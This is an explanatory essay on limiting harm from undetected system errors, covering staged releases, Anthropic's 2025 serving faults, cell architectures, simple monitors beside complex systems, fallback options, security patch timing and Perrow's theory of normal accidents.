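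Similar models could cause trouble even when they are right. Suppose 20 funds each decide to sell £50 million of a bond, and dealers can absorb £200 million a day without a large fall in price. If the funds sell over several weeks, dealers can absorb the sales. But if similar models lead all the funds to sell on the same day, dealers face £1 billion of sales, five times what they can absorb. The price may then fall far enough to force other funds to sell.

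Both institutions described what could happen, not losses that anyone had traced to AI. Shared assumptions in mortgage ratings before 2008 did cause measured harm, but those ratings came from conventional statistical models. Test scores cannot show whether shared mistakes would cause such losses, because two models may choose the same wrong answer in an exam while the firms that use them hold different assets, serve different clients and limit their losses differently.

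To measure the risk, regulators would need to know which models influenced which trades, and whether firms with similar models traded in the same direction more often than other firms did. They would also have to allow for news that gives everyone a reason to sell, just as Spiro had to allow for forecasters and models both moving towards the truth.

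## How damage is limited when an error gets through

Testing, voting and second models all let some errors through. The harm such an error does depends on how many people encounter it before someone stops it, and on what they can use in the meantime. Engineers can prepare for both without knowing what the error will be.

### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a change to a small share of users first and extends it to more users only if no problems appear. If they do, the developer rolls back the change by restoring the previous version.

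Suppose an AI service handles 100 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version that fails once in a million requests. The new version handles a million requests a day, so it fails once a day on average. By the 3/n rule, the chance of at least one failure reaches 95% after three days. If the developer had released the version to everyone, it would have failed about 300 times in those three days instead of about three.

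The developer learns of the fault only if someone recognises a failure. The number of days needed for a 95% chance of that is

3 / (failure rate × daily requests in the trial × share of failures recognised)

For a trial of a million requests a day, this gives:

| Failure rate | Every failure recognised | One failure in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 43 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 days | 30 days |
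| 1 in 100 million | 300 days | 8 years |

A single failure is hard to recognise because people also complain about versions that work properly. If users complain about one good answer in a thousand, the trial brings in about 1,000 complaints a day, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 30, so nobody would notice one more. To stand out clearly on a single day, the fault would have to occur a hundred times as often, causing about 100 extra complaints.

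Staged release therefore works best against faults that often cause failures, including those behind some of the worst simultaneous failures. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected computers and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But a trial can't reveal a fault if nothing triggers it during the trial. Microsoft's faulty gateway fix ran for more than three months before the outage of November 2026, and a trial in spring would miss a fault that appears only on 29 February.

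Rollback does not always work. *Safe Software Deployment* (CISA, FBI and ACSC, 2024), by American and Australian security agencies, advises software makers to have an emergency stop for releases and to take extra care where automatic rollback is impossible. It was impossible in the CrowdStrike crashes, so technicians had to visit the computers. Rollback can also fail if the new version has saved data in a form that the old one cannot read.

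### Three faults in running Claude

Anthropic tests changes on small groups of users and runs evaluations, but in August and September 2025 it took weeks to find three faults that made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces all three to the software and servers that run the models.

On 5 August, the system began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers shared work among servers unexpectedly sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message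 go to the wrong type of server.

A second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third fault. Before choosing a token, the system finds the most likely candidates. Different parts of that calculation used different levels of precision, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and that token was dropped. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But it had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This fault sometimes made a fast, approximate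 method of finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 40% of those that go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong server, the model's score falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Two runs of a 1,000-question test would usually differ by more than that even if every question went to the right server. Each run would need about 125,000 questions for the drop to be twice the usual chance variation.

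At 16%, the drop would be more than six points. A 1,000-question test should show a drop that large, but only if the test questions went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such errors.

Small trial groups probably missed the faults because a trial produces fewer bad answers than a full release. The routing fault also grew later, because of a change that looked harmless. The compiler fault may have behaved differently in a trial if the servers were handling different batch sizes.

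Users noticed the errors, but their complaints in early August looked like the usual variation. By the end of the month there were enough complaints to prompt an investigation. The symptoms differed from one platform to another, though, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine change made that day. Anthropic reversed the faulty setting after eight days and corrected the routing after 30. Its engineers spent most of that time working out what was wrong, and a faster rollback system would not have shortened that work.

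### Separate cells

Engineers can also divide a system so that a failure in one part can't reach the rest. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes how Amazon's cloud business does this. Each *cell* is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and database, and handles a fixed group of customers. A simple router sends each request to the right cell. If one cell fails, 90% of requests are unaffected in a system with ten cells, and 99% in a system with a hundred.

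Cells also contain failures that would otherwise spread. Some requests crash any server that processes them. If the system passes such a request to another server after each crash, the request can bring down one server after another, but with cells it can only reach servers in the customer's own cell. The same boundary stops an overloaded group of servers from passing its work to other customers' servers, as happened at Microsoft. Engineers can also release a change to one cell at a time, so that a bad change affects few customers.

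If each cell is as reliable as one large system, ten cells will have ten times as many failures, but each failure will affect a tenth as many people. Average total harm stays the same if harm is proportional to the number of people affected. But AWS argues that cells should fail less often and recover faster, because each one is small enough for engineers to test at its maximum load. Testing a very large service at full load would often cost too much.

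AWS suggests asking, when considering cells, whether it is better for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail or for 5% of customers to have all their requests fail. The answer depends on what the requests are for. If failures are random and programs can retry, one retry cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.25%, and few customers will notice. But if a task needs 50 requests that must all succeed the first time, 92% of tasks will fail. It is then much better for 5% of customers to lose service completely, especially if the others can help them, as neighbouring hospitals can.

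Cells are still vulnerable to failures in whatever they share. AWS acknowledges that the router is a single point of failure and recommends keeping it as simple as possible. The router should also hold its own copy of the list that assigns customers to cells, so that it can keep working if the software that manages the list fails. Cells normally run the same program, so a calendar fault would affect all of them on the same day. AWS says it did not design cells to protect against the failure of something they all depend on.

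Cells also cost more to build and need special tools to run. Smaller cells contain failures better, but there are more of them to manage, and each must still be large enough for the biggest customer it serves.

### A simple monitor beside a complex system

A monitor can prevent some failures from causing any harm. It continuously checks a complex system and, when that system fails dangerously, puts the equipment into a safe state, for example by shutting down a reactor.

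Engineers can't work out how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates, because a situation that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby found in 2011 that they can multiply a different pair of numbers. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains the result. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails dangerously on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Then

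chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

The complex system and its monitor can both fail on the same demand only if the complex system fails and the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is imperfect depends on how engineers built it, and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A difficult demand may make the complex system more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into a perfect monitor. So for given values of p_A (the probability that the complex system fails on a demand) and p_B (the probability that the monitor is imperfect), the two events are independent. The product of p_A and p_B is an upper limit on the probability that both fail, because an imperfect monitor may still work on that demand.

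If the complex system fails once in a thousand demands, and there is a 0.1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Testers could support the one-in-a-thousand figure with about 3,000 tests without a failure, whereas testing the whole system to one in a million would take three million.

However, engineers only have estimates of p_A and p_B, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. If they misread what the plant needs in an emergency, for example, the complex system may fail and the monitor may fail with it. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a term C, the probability of a shared cause that makes both fail. If P_A and P_B are the engineers' average estimates, the probability of a joint failure is at most

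C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

The table gives joint failures per million demands when the complex system fails once in a thousand.

| Confidence that the monitor is perfect | No shared cause | Shared cause once in 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 110 |
| 99% | 10 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 11 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10.1 |

According to the textbook chapter, the British nuclear industry does not accept claims that shared causes are rarer than one in 100,000. At that level, 10 of the 11 joint failures in the third row come from the shared cause. Making the complex system ten times as reliable would lower the total from 11 to only 10.1, so engineers would do better to look for misunderstandings in the requirements.

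It is also hard to justify 99.9% confidence that a program is perfect. A proof helps, but the proof software may be unsound or the specification incomplete. One can interpret the figure as the share of similar programs, built by the same methods, that are perfect. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would need about 3,000 such programs without a fault to support the figure with 95% confidence. Nobody has a record like that, so the figure depends on judgement.

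The bound helps only if the monitor is simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect. A program that rejects any dose above a fixed maximum might qualify, although it could still miss something that the AI model it checks also misses, such as the lower limit for infants. If the monitor is a second language model, p_B is practically 1, so the bound is practically the same as the first model's own failure rate. The second model may still catch many errors, but engineers would have to measure how many.

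The calculation also assumes that the monitor can tell when the complex system has failed, and that a safe state exists. A train can be made safe by stopping it, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option. The monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the complex system fails dangerously once in a million demands, and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 10,000, about 99% of its interventions will be unnecessary. Unnecessary interventions cause expensive interruptions at a reactor, and they led to fatal crashes on the 737 MAX.

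### Something to fall back on

When a faulty system is stopped, the quickest substitute is often the previous version, whose behaviour users already know. Some customers stay one or two versions behind for this reason. CISA, the FBI and the ACSC warn that old versions may lack important security fixes. Attackers can study a fix to learn what flaw it corrects, which makes everyone who has not installed it an easier target.

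A second supplier protects against a fault that only the first one has. But when the first fails, all its customers may need the second on the same day. If one company serves 60% of a market and its only rival serves the other 40%, an outage at the larger company could raise demand at the rival to two and a half times its usual level. A hospital can pay the rival to reserve capacity, but that means paying every month for something it may use once in several years. It would also have to send the rival some real work from time to time to find problems, such as expired passwords, before an outage.

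Manual procedures depend least on other companies, but they are slow. A hospital pharmacy might receive 100 prescriptions an hour and be able to process all of them by computer but only 60 on paper. After a six-hour outage, 240 prescriptions would be waiting. If the restored computer system could handle 110 an hour, clearing the backlog would take another 24 hours. After a 12-hour outage, it would take 48. Because backlogs clear so slowly, even a modest improvement in speed on paper is worth having.

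CISA and its partners recommend regular training and simulated incidents to keep staff in practice, because people can't learn how to react while a system is failing. A pharmacy could spend one quiet hour a month working on paper, though this would delay 40 prescriptions. The exercise might also reveal hidden dependencies, such as backup forms that staff can print only from the computer system.

Some systems can keep running with fewer functions. After two outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, set out to change how its software handles a corrupt configuration file. The software would return to an earlier working configuration or let traffic through without one of its security scores, instead of rejecting visitors' requests. The second option keeps websites running but could let some attacks through, and Cloudflare (2025) expected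 to let customers of some services choose whether to accept that risk.

None of these substitutes helps until someone knows that the main system is wrong.

### When a security fix cannot wait

Staged release delays a security fix for most customers, leaving them exposed to the flaw for longer. If a software maker releases a fix to 1% of customers and waits a week, attackers may be able to work out the flaw from the fix and attack the other 99%.

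Customers face a similar choice about when to install a fix. Waiting helps only if others install it first and reveal its faults, and it leaves the customer open to attack in the meantime. Suppose waiting three days cuts an organisation's chance of a serious outage from a faulty fix from 0.5% to 0.1%, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of breaking in each day, waiting adds about 0.3 points of risk, so the choice is nearly even, assuming an outage and a break-in do equal harm. If the daily chance is 1%, waiting adds about three points and the organisation should install the fix at once.

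Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with an effort to protect customers against a critical flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The company started a staged release of a change that let its software inspect larger requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds. This triggered a fault that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. A newer version of the same software, written in another programming language, did not have the fault.

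Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change went out. If the engineers had first sent the change to a few servers, including some with the older software, and waited ten minutes, they would probably have caught the fault. That delay would have mattered little to customers' security. After a similar outage on 18 November, Cloudflare had decided to release such changes in stages, but it had not finished the work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that this work was complete.

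Official advice has moved towards speed, mainly because AI helps attackers find and use flaws sooner. The 2024 guidance from CISA and its partners lets software makers decide how much faster an urgent fix should go out than a routine one, and urges them to improve their release methods instead of slowing releases down. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to install updates as soon as possible, ideally automatically. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reports that the centre also reminds them to test updates on their own systems and consider installing them in phases. In 2026 the centre warned of a coming "patch wave" of urgent fixes. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that it advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems.

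The most detailed current rules come from CISA, the US cyber defence agency. On 10 June 2026 it ordered civilian federal agencies to sort security flaws by risk, so that they fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others (CISA, 2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadline depends on whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Deadlines run from three to 60 days, and the least urgent repairs can wait for the next major upgrade. For the most serious flaws, the accompanying guidance recommends installing fixes within 24 hours, after collecting evidence of any break-in.

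An agency that cannot safely install a fix in three days can instead disable the vulnerable software or disconnect it from the internet (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026). Either step gives the agency time to test the fix, provided it can work without the system. New Zealand's cyber security centre similarly advises organisations to reduce the number of systems that attackers can reach and to assume that some attacks will succeed (NCSC New Zealand, *Frontier AI*, 2026).

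*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the American deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that other organisations may mistake them for a general standard. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an early example of the pace, an order that came six days after the emergency fixes and gave agencies two more days.

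Three days is long enough to find a fault that crashes every computer, but not one that causes one failure in a million uses. Sorting flaws by risk also helps because it shows which repairs can wait, so staff rush fewer changes.

### Do safeguards prevent accidents or cause them?

Every defence described here adds parts to a system, and those parts can fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see, which Perrow called complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene.

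Perrow thought that added safeguards could make matters worse by creating more interactions. One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of metal added there as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. He also saw a conflict in how to manage these systems. Tight coupling requires strict central control, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. He doubted that an organisation could do both.

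Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On a carrier, officers gave orders in the normal way during quiet periods, but when aircraft were landing, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. The researchers credited these safety records to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes without fear of punishment. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

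Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school. But Sagan found a series of near misses, some involving warning systems and other safeguards, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better.

Recent software failures provide some support for Perrow. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers turned off their testing tool with a kill switch, which was built to disable faulty rules quickly. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. Cloudflare (2026) traced another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change meant to replace a risky manual task with an automatic one. The change was part of the safety programme it had started after the earlier outages.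 Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 is another example, because it hid a second fault for months.

These cases show that safeguards can cause failures, but not that they cause more than they prevent. Engineers write detailed accounts of outages but seldom of the times a kill switch worked. Cloudflare had used its kill switch successfully several times before. Some safeguards also loosen the coupling that worried Perrow, even though they add parts. A staged release gives people time to intervene, and cells stop one part of a system from affecting another.

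A long safe record can't settle the argument either. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without an accident show only that accidents probably happen less than once every ten years. Perrow never said how often they should happen, so almost any record is compatible with his theory. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they would have left out an organisation with the same habits but worse luck.

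High-reliability methods are hard to apply to rare software faults in practice because they depend on people learning from frequent small mistakes. An aircraft carrier's crew may land dozens of aircraft in a day and can discuss each poor approach afterwards. CrowdStrike's engineers had no such warnings before their outage. CISA and its partners advise companies to investigate near misses as seriously as real incidents, but a company with a fault like CrowdStrike's would have to create its own near misses, for example by sending a damaged file to a few test machines.
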